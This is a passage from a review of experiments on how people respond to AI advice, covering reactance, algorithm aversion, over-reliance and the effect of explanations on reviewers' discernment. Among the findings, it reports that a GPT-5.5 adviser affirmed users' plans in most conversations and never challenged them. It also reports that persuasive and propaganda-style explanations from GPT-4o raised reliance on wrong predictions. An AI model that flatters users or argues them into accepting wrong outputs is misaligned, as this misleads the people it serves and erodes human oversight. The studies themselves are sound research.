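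Seeing the AI's prediction did not significantly increase how often or how far people left the predicted range. If people wanted to prove the machine wrong, at least one of these should have increased. On average, people who saw the prediction ended up 4.3 percentage points below the range and those who saw nothing 2.9 points below, counting anyone inside the range as zero.

However, they did give less on average, with the share falling from 35.8% without a prediction to 31.5% with one. This is weak evidence of reactance, because a person who cuts a gift from 100 points to 55 has still done what the model predicted, and giving less also leaves the giver with more money. Gorny and colleagues considered whether the prediction had worked as a hint about what other people give, but found no significant difference between the groups in beliefs about others' giving or about what was appropriate.

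Among the 346 people who scored above the median on trait reactance, those who saw the AI's prediction went about 3.6 points further below their range than those who saw none. The prediction had no significant effect on the other participants. But the comparison was exploratory, and participants filled in the reactance scale after deciding.

The largest drop came when the overseer withheld the prediction. These participants gave about 29% of their points and ended up 4.1 points further below the predicted range than people in the group without predictions. This difference was significant on a *t*-test (*p* = 0.025) but not on the rank test that Gorny and colleagues had chosen for their main analysis (*p* = 0.112). If the effect is real, the AI's prediction can't have provoked it, because these participants never saw one. Gorny and colleagues suggest that the participants were punishing an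 unkind decision. The effect may also have been reactance against the overseer, who had denied them something others received.

The experiment bears only indirectly on advice, since a prediction doesn't recommend anything and people who saw one tended not to regard it as advice. It also provides no evidence about the effect of explanation, because all three groups read the same description of how the tool worked.

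### Blunt and polite chatbots

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance directly. They asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to ignore good guidance, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot what they intended to do. The chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and should not do. The polite version made a suggestion. The third, which the researchers call "verbal leakage", pretended to let a criticism slip before correcting itself. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote the messages, but its age matters little here because the researchers had already decided on the correction and used the model only to word it.

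| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Answers stating an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Felt threat differed substantially between the direct and polite versions (*d* = 0.77), and some people explicitly described a backfire. One participant wrote that the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that its advice was correct. Yet average threat and anger stayed in the lower half of the scale in every group, so most people were at worst mildly annoyed.

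The intention figures need some caution. A researcher derived them by coding written answers to a question about an imagined situation, so they don't measure anyone's actual diet or bedtime. The statistical test also treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people.

Some of the polite messages also gave a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables could be healthier or that public transport would reduce the user's carbon footprint, while the published examples of direct messages give none. Part of the apparent benefit of politeness may therefore come from the reasons, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Several participants in the direct group said they wanted fuller responses, which fits either explanation.

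### Detailed rationales and felt autonomy

Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) found some support in *The Transparency Paradox* for the idea that a long justification can itself feel like pressure. They gave 557 students, mostly in business subjects, ten workplace decisions such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. One group saw each recommendation in a brief statement, and the other saw it with six to eight bullet points of reasoning. After each scenario, the students rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision."

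Felt autonomy averaged 3.73 out of 5 with the detailed rationales and 3.84 with the brief statements (*d* = −0.19). The average student in the brief group scored higher than only about 58% of the detailed group. The paper reports results for six of the ten scenarios. Autonomy was lower with detailed rationales in all six, but the difference was significant in only two.

Margondai and colleagues offer several explanations. The most relevant to oversight is that a complete rationale makes the analysis seem finished and leaves the human only to approve it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also write that no earlier research had examined how AI transparency affects perceived autonomy, but Sankaran and colleagues had done so in 2021. In that study, explanations had no significant overall effect on autonomy, and the small difference was in the opposite direction.

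The subgroup results are less reliable than the main one. Margondai and colleagues compared the effect across five personality traits, gender, age, year of study, experience with AI and the complexity of the decision. With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. They conclude that detailed explanations help people who are high in openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, but the benefit for them was 0.06 points on a five-point scale. They also say that the loss of autonomy disappears by the ages of 23 to 25, but the estimated loss was slightly larger for people aged 26 and over than for the youngest students. The oldest group had only 35 people, so neither result is much evidence about experienced professionals.

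Feeling less ownership of a decision is also different from reactance, which involves anger or an urge to resist. A student can agree with eight good reasons and feel that the AI did most of the work without feeling either. The students never had to accept or reject a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether lower autonomy would have made them more likely to refuse or more likely to give in. When asked at the end about working with AI in general, the two groups reported almost identical autonomy (3.38 with detailed rationales and 3.37 without).

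### The missing test of missing reasons

A common claim is that people resist AI advice because nobody tells them the reasons for it. An experiment that tests this has to vary whether people are given a reason, measure felt threat, and record what people do. Few studies come close to doing all three.

The closest study is *Don’t touch that dial*, the 2023 thermostat experiment. Its 500 participants gave the range of temperatures they liked in winter, then imagined getting a message from a smart thermostat about a new setting. The setting was either inside their range or two degrees below it, and the message used "might", "has", "will" or "must" to describe the change. Half of the participants also got the current outdoor temperature, humidity and wind speed as a justification.

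Without the weather report, people had more negative thoughts (2.83 against 2.44 on a five-point scale) and more anger (1.77 against 1.49). They also felt somewhat more threatened (2.71 against 2.46), but this difference did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow for their many comparisons. When the new temperature was within people's range, they were equally willing to accept it with or without a reason. When it was too cold for them, their stated willingness was higher with the weather report (3.46) than without it (2.82).

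The researchers also found that reactance statistically accounted for the effect of the missing reason on acceptance, but another of their results casts doubt on this explanation. Replacing "might" with "must" raised felt threat from 2.21 to 3.03, far more than leaving out the reason did, but had no significant effect on acceptance. If reactance made people refuse, "must" should have led to more refusals. "Must" may also have made the change seem more necessary, so that the two effects cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that the weather report gave people a reason to think the change was sensible, which made them both less annoyed and more willing to accept it.

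Ge and Jiang also varied the reason, but their experiments on preselected detergents involved only hypothetical purchases and no AI. The note both gave the reason and told people they could refuse. Reading it was optional, and in the first experiment the survey platform did not record who opened it, so some people offered the note may never have seen the reason.

Other experiments vary the explanation and study agreement or compliance, but start from theories other than reactance. Westphal, Vössing and colleagues base the three experiments in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* on cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. An experiment set in an online rental market, *explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation*, draws on loss aversion and sunk costs. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), people saw an AI classifier's output with a meaningful explanation,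 with a "placebic" one that only looked like an explanation, or with none. Overall agreement did not differ significantly, but people who were uncomfortable with new technology agreed more when there was no explanation, the opposite of what the common claim implies.

| Study | Reason varied | Reactance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzsimons and Lehmann | No | Trait scale in two of four experiments | Choices, with real samples at stake for some |
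| Sankaran and colleagues | Yes | Predicted for another user | None |
| *Don’t touch that dial* | Yes | Threat, anger and negative thoughts | Stated willingness to accept |
| Gorny and colleagues | No | Trait scale | Gifts of real money |
| Cox and colleagues | Only through differences in wording | Threat and anger | Stated intention |
| Margondai and colleagues | Brief or detailed | None, only felt autonomy | None |
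| Ge and Jiang | Yes, with permission to refuse | Suspicion and compulsion | Hypothetical purchase |

None of these studies both varied whether a reason was given and measured felt threat in a decision with real consequences. The claim that unexplained AI advice causes reactance therefore rests mainly on one experiment with an imaginary thermostat, in which the effects were modest and most people felt little anger. Sankaran and colleagues found no overall effect, and they found the opposite effect for the thermostat in their own study. The claim may still be true, particularly for advice that goes against what a person wants, but there is no good evidence yet that a missing reason makes people reject AI advice through reactance. None of these experiments involved professionals reviewing cases as part of their job.

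An energy company that already adjusts its customers' thermostats could easily run a better test. It could send a reason for the change to a randomly chosen half of them, count how often each group overrides the change, and ask a sample from both groups how much pressure they felt. A third group that received an equally long message without a reason would show whether the reason itself mattered.

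## Experiments comparing AI advice with human advice

Algorithm aversion can also make people reject AI advice. Researchers usually test for it by asking participants to choose between an algorithm and a person, or by labeling the same advice as coming from one or the other. The best-known experiments predate today's language models. They used statistical formulas or plain averages as the algorithms, and participants got no reasons for any particular number.

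### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and got feedback, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

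The model forecast more accurately than the participants, missing by 23.1 percentiles on average in the practice round, compared with 26.7 for them. In the paid round, it would have earned them $1.78 rather than $1.38. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 in the other group. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

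The result held in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's instead of their own. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though this difference was not significant in the smaller of the two airline studies (*p* = 0.11).

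Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger airline study, people in the control group expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen both perform expected 16 and 9, which was closer to the truth, though they still expected the model to do better than they would.

Betting against a forecaster is harder to defend when one believes it is better. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it err chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Nobody pressured participants to accept the model, so distrust after an error explains this drop better than reactance does.

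### Letting people adjust the forecasts

The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; printed in *Management Science* in 2018). They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

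In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people can't have valued being able to adjust the forecasts mainly as a way to correct the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much.

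This is close to what reactance theory would predict, since choosing the fixed model meant giving up every later decision. But the researchers did not measure whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, and a further experiment suggests that the effect has little to do with algorithms. When participants could adjust the forecasts, the share choosing a statistical algorithm rose from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%.

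Using the model more usually made people more accurate. In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and could choose their method for the second.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted without limit | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

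Participants chose their own methods, so careless forecasters may have been more common in some rows than in others. The evidence for the advantage of limited over unlimited adjustment is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned which of the two each person could choose.

But agreeing to use a model does not guarantee better forecasts. In an earlier draft of the paper, 1,040 people predicted airline traffic, and the option of overruling 10 of 20 forecasts raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 77%. People given this option had no smaller average error than people without it, partly because those who overruled the model often made forecasts far from the model's. A later replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control* (2024), only partly confirmed the benefit of letting people adjust forecasts. It also found that letting people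 choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, while letting them change the model's inputs did not.

Tight limits worked well in these tasks because the model already had all the information participants had. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when the forecaster knows something the algorithm doesn't. Hart, the nurse who noticed the dialysis catheter, needed to be able to refuse the fluids altogether. It is therefore slightly worrying for oversight that 68% of participants accepted the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two percentiles. A reviewer who is allowed to make only small changes to a risk score could be satisfied with the arrangement and still be unable to correct a serious error.

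### Preferring the algorithm's label

Logg, Minson and Moore, by contrast, found that people relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Besides the weight-guessing task, they asked 215 people to forecast the chart positions of songs, and 286 to predict how much someone would like a potential date. The algorithm label again raised the average weight of advice, from 0.21 to 0.37 for songs and from 0.26 to 0.38 for dates. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and on average the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

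People who show algorithm appreciation, giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, can still give the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, some people read that their advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 estimates. On average, people moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's (weights of advice of 0.24 and 0.34). To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards one stranger's estimate and nearly all the way towards the average of 314, so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

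Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave advice less weight than the public did, largely ignoring it whether it was labeled as coming from people or from an algorithm. When the advice carried the algorithm label, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Only three forecasts were scored, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. Still, this is one of the few studies here of people who make similar judgments at work.

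### How both findings can be right

The experiments that found aversion to algorithms and those that found appreciation mostly studied people in different situations. Participants in Logg's experiments knew nothing about the algorithm's past errors. The control groups in the 2015 studies didn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups either preferred the algorithm or were about evenly divided. Aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm make mistakes.

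Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from 2015 but gave participants no information about performance. They had 403 people choose between relying on the algorithm and relying on either themselves or another participant.

| Rival to the algorithm | What people knew about its accuracy | Share choosing the algorithm |
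|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Nothing | 88% |
| Themselves | Nothing | 66% |
| Themselves | Its average error | 32% in a laboratory, 47% online |
| Themselves, with a right to adjust its forecasts | Its average error | 68% to 76% |

The first two rows come from Logg's experiment and the other two from the experiments on adjustable forecasts. The two sets used different tasks and samples, so small gaps between them mean little. But the gap between the first two rows, which comes from a single experiment, suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms reflects people's high opinion of their own judgment.

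The two sets of experiments also often recorded different responses. Someone who moves her estimate 40% of the way towards an algorithm's, but only 30% of the way towards a person's, counts as showing appreciation. If she had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she might well choose her own, and the same attitude would then count as aversion.

Personal taste may also affect how people respond to AI advice. Yeomans, Shah, Mullainathan and Kleinberg (2019), in *Making Sense of Recommendations*, compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The system predicted better, but people preferred human recommendations, partly because they found it easier to understand how a person would choose a joke. Of the founding studies, this one comes closest to suggesting that people disfavor unexplained advice because it is unexplained. It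 doesn't show reactance, though, since people can avoid a method they don't understand without feeling that it threatens their freedom. Also, unlike the accuracy of a sepsis flag, which doesn't depend on the nurse's opinion, the accuracy of a joke recommendation depends entirely on the listener's reaction.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. Where people saw the AI as more capable and tailoring as unnecessary, they preferred AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37).

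This account fits many of the earlier results. People who have just seen a model make mistakes think it less capable, and a joke has to suit one person's sense of humour. It also fits Beebe's objection that the sepsis alert's algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia. On this view, an excellent average record may not persuade a reviewer who doubts that the system has accounted for the particular case in front of her. The framework is less useful for predicting reactions to a new tool, because its predictions depend on how people see that tool, and someone has to ask them first.

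*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered two decades of consumer research, with 440 effects and 76,142 participants. It found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence and performance. Later experiments may have used different tasks as well as better AI, so the trend doesn't prove that any one group of people changed its mind.

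The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The conflict could be due to the different sets of studies they pooled, but it is a reason not to treat either average as settled.

These preferences may not carry over to behaviour at work. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in attitudes than in actions, and Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies. An average of −0.21 for a mixture of consumer responses is therefore weak evidence that reviewers will reject AI advice.

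A third meta-analysis, *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. Overall, the remedies reduced aversion slightly (0.23). Those that changed the context of the interaction worked better (*g* = 0.55) than those that changed the person or the algorithm. The main results include no separate figure for explanations, so they are no evidence that explanations work better or worse than other remedies.

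Their two examples of promising remedies are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither explains the advice, and while both might lead people to agree with it more often, they would not help a reviewer tell good advice from bad.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

On average, people can mildly prefer human advice and still rely far too much on AI, accepting most of what it tells them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always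 got them wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had generated beforehand. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

A second experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence and accuracy. When no money was at stake, access to AI cut the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Other participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Yet they declined only 2% of the time with AI available, compared with 21% without it.

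The incentive made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their rate of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. In the third experiment, when the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes.

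In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. People declined 1% of the time when nothing was at stake and 7% when money was, compared with 35% and 39% without AI. There is little sign here that the advice drove people back to their own judgment, although unrequested advice might be expected to provoke reactance.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes slightly too far, since participants didn't know the questions were ones the model would fail. Newer models the researchers tried, such as GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to good answers from AI could reasonably have expected another one. Still, the experiments show that people often fail to notice when such trust is misplaced, and that a plausible answer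 makes them feel they know enough.

The rates also can't be used to estimate over-reliance in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident friend might have had the same effect. They also didn't vary whether the AI gave reasons. The most useful result for oversight is the loss of the third option. A reviewer who would otherwise have passed a doubtful case to a colleague may decide it herself once an AI has offered an answer.

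### Trusted advisers with no effect on donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on donations to a malaria charity that compared AI and human advisers in live conversation. About a quarter of the 572 participants acted as the human advisers. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 prize after chatting with GPT-5.5, chatting with one of the human advisers, or receiving no advice. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

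People rated the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers, at 5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.92). They also found it more rational (*d* = 0.98) and its advice more convincing (*d* = 0.91). But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. The evidence that AI advice had no effect on donations, compared with no advice, was weak, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

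The advisers' recommendations help explain why the higher ratings made no visible difference. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans, so people who followed the advice exactly would have given about the same on average in either group. When the researchers put the decision to the AI model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It suggested far less to real users, which Maier and colleagues attribute to its accommodating their views.

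People reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than human advisers had (*d* = 0.27), but there was no such difference in how they split the money. A hospital that asked its nurses whether an AI's advice had influenced them could get a similarly misleading answer.

Maier and colleagues also measured reactance, with three items adapted from a scale for health warnings.

| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | AI adviser | Human adviser | *d* |
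|---|---|---|---|
| "The advisor annoyed me." | 1.34 | 1.83 | −0.47 |
| "The advisor was exaggerating." | 1.26 | 1.48 | −0.32 |
| "This advisor tried to manipulate me." | 1.41 | 1.58 | −0.18 |

All the averages are low, so neither adviser provoked much reactance. The AI scored significantly lower on annoyance and exaggeration, but not on manipulation, the item closest to feeling that one's freedom is threatened. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they had been talking to a human. When the researchers limited the human-adviser group to those people, the differences on annoyance and exaggeration were no longer significant. Suspicion of being deceived may have caused some of the annoyance, though a smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect.

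The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 65 for the human advisers, and justified its recommendations much more often, so long justifications don't always annoy people. But the AI also affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged the people it advised. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them, whether AI or human, were less likely to feel manipulated.

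Chugunova and Sele (2020) offer another possible reason for low reactance to AI. After reviewing more than 110 experiments, they concluded that people respond less emotionally and socially to automated agents than to humans. If so, a nurse might resent an order from her superior more than the same order from software. The donation experiment can't test this, because the AI almost never told people anything they might have resented. An AI system that checks human decisions has to disagree with people at least sometimes.

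### A reviewer with no human adviser to choose

In most oversight schemes, every output the reviewer sees comes from the same AI system, and her alternative is her own judgment or further investigation, not advice from another person. A 0.15 increase in the weight of advice due to a label may matter to a company deciding how to describe its product, but it doesn't show how often the reviewer will accept an output or whether she will be right to.

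The choices between an algorithm and one's own judgment are more relevant, but participants made them in advance, for a whole series of forecasts. A reviewer decides one case at a time, with the AI's answer already on her screen. One group in the first experiment on adjustable forecasts worked in almost the same way. They saw each of the model's forecasts before entering their own, and could use or ignore it. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who see a forecast before forming an opinion start from the model's number. People who would refuse to commit to an algorithm in advance may therefore still follow it closely once they see its answer.

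The loss of confidence after an error also depends on feedback that a reviewer may not get. Participants in the 2015 studies learned the true result after every practice forecast. A nurse who gives antibiotics after a sepsis flag may never learn whether the patient had sepsis, since a patient who recovers might have recovered without them. She will tend to notice the obvious errors, so her trust in the system could end up too low or too high.

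None of these experiments measured discernment, meaning how well people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Logg and colleagues gave people mostly good advice, and Marcoccia and colleagues gave advice that was nearly always wrong. Subtracting one experiment's acceptance rate from the other's wouldn't measure discernment either, because the tasks and the people were different. To measure it, researchers have to give the same reviewers a mixture of right and wrong outputs from one system and record which ones they accept. They don't need a human adviser for comparison.

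## Experiments that add an explanation to AI advice

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers give two groups the same AI advice and show only one group the reasons for it. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" means explainable AI), Haag (2026) pooled experiments of this kind with 7,706 participants. Explanations raised accuracy by a standardised mean difference of 0.09 (95% CI 0.01 to 0.16).

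An effect of 0.09 is very small. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, it would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred. The advice itself seems to matter much more. Haag compared people who got explained advice with people who got no AI help and found a difference of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). The two figures come from partly different experiments, so subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 gives only a rough estimate of what the advice contributes.

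Haag also graded each study with a tool that medical researchers use to judge whether a trial's flaws could have distorted its result. Some researchers did not report how they assigned participants to groups, some excluded participants after assigning them, and some published no plan for their analysis. Flaws like these can inflate an effect. For example, a researcher who decides late in a study which participants were "inattentive" may remove more poor scorers from one group than from the other.

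| Risk of bias | Studies | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The study counts cover the whole meta-analysis, including experiments without an AI-only group. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), so we can no longer rule out an effect of zero. The true average is probably below 0.09 because the best studies found the smallest benefit, although the drop is trivial in itself and the high-risk group is small.

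The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag did not cover written arguments from language models as a separate kind.

Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 6 points and of wrong advice by 18. Accuracy stays the same, because 0.75 × 6 equals 0.25 × 18, but discernment falls by 12 points. Suppose another explanation lowers acceptance of right advice by 5 points and of wrong advice by 15. Accuracy again stays the same, but discernment rises by 10 points. Both explanations would appear useless in a meta-analysis of accuracy, although the first does harm and the second could be valuable to a hospital most concerned about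 acting on false alarms.

Haag measured only accuracy, and could not test whether the effect of explanations depended on how accurate the AI was, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures or varied too little. Only experiments that report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately can show what produces the average effect.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

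In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues examined whether explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, explanations made people accept the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI is usually right, accepting more of its advice raises accuracy but doesn't help a reviewer notice errors.

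A better criterion is that an explanation informs people only if it raises their discernment, the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, by more than chance would produce. This criterion is slightly biased against explanations that produce very high agreement, because when people accept nearly all advice, both rates approach 100% and the gap has to shrink.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested written arguments from a language model. Each of their 320 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year, from a list of personal details, or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for every case and was right about 72% to 76% of the time on incomes and 67% to 69% on students.

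Within each task, people saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one of three kinds of explanation, which made eight groups of 40. For the neutral version, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction. For the other two, they asked for "a persuasive style" and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In the propaganda version, GPT-4o described one woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and wrote that any doubt about one student's outcome would be "a baseless attack".

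The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts, so the groups received the same advice and differed only in the argument for it. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of display (*p* = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. The explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (*p* = 0.03). People who read neutral explanations followed it more than people who saw bare predictions (*t* = 2.83, *p* = 0.03, *d* ≈ 0.45). The increase for persuasive explanations (*d* ≈ 0.37) narrowly missed significance. The propaganda texts produced no significant increase, perhaps because readers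 noticed how bad the arguments were.

People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest in the group that saw no explanation. In the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Discernment therefore seems to have fallen, though the researchers had not planned this comparison and report no significance test for it. The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of a fall. When an AI is right about 70% of the time, even a 5-point rise in acceptance of all its advice would raise accuracy by only 2 points, and a study with groups of this size could easily fail to detect that.

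Two smaller results are consistent with this. About 30% of people who saw bare predictions and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% for persuasive explanations and 24% for propaganda, but these differences were not statistically significant. People also took longer to decide after reading propaganda, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. They may have spent the extra time looking for flaws in the argument, but their decisions were no more accurate.

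GPT-4o was no longer a current model when the paper appeared. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the style of the texts varied between prompts in much the same way, but they did not show the newer texts to participants.

The car experiment used a later model, GPT-5.1. With written explanations, acceptance of right advice rose significantly, from 69.9% to 74.6% (*p* = 0.007). Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant (*p* = 0.52). The lack of significance doesn't show that explanations left acceptance of wrong advice unchanged, so these results don't establish that explanations improved discernment.

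Mishra and colleagues reject this reading because they also tested whether explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.39). One effect can be significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ. The experiment was also much better at detecting changes in acceptance of right advice, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong. People made only about 480 decisions on wrong advice with explanations and 480 without, so a 4.7-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice, the same as for right advice, could have gone undetected.

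Measured discernment rose from 9.9 to 12.3 points. Treating the decisions as independent gives a 95% interval for this change that runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. The result is compatible with a useful improvement but provides little evidence of one.

### Trained tutors and GPT-4's reasons

People who know a task well might get more from an explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Both groups judged whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise, meaning praise that is sincere and specific and credits the student's effort. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers.

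Each participant worked through 20 replies with each of five displays: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasoning, the verdict with the relevant words highlighted, and the verdict with both. GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 of every 20 replies. The published accuracy and over-reliance figures are enough to calculate discernment. For the display without AI, the table shows how often participants' answers matched the verdict they had not seen.

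| Display | Tutors: wrong verdicts accepted | Tutors: discernment | Others: wrong verdicts accepted | Others: discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 23.3 | 53.6% | 24.1 |
| Verdict alone | 66.0% | 13.4 | 75.5% | 11.1 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 14.3 | 79.2% | 10.9 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 9.5 | 79.7% | 8.7 |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 12.3 | 83.9% | 8.1 |

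Showing the verdict at all had the largest effect, cutting the gap by 10 points for tutors and 13 for the others. People's judgments separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones better before they saw its answer than after. They still became slightly more accurate after seeing it, because they moved towards a system that was right 80% of the time.

Written reasoning raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by a further 6 points on average (*p* = 0.004), and acceptance of right verdicts by about 3. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People typically spent 10 to 12 seconds on each reply with written reasoning, compared with 6 or 7 with a bare verdict.

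The figures for wrong verdicts rest on only four replies per person for each display, so the small differences between rows mean little. Chen and colleagues also made sure the AI was right on the first five tasks, to keep people from losing confidence in it. This may have made people trust the AI more than they otherwise would have.

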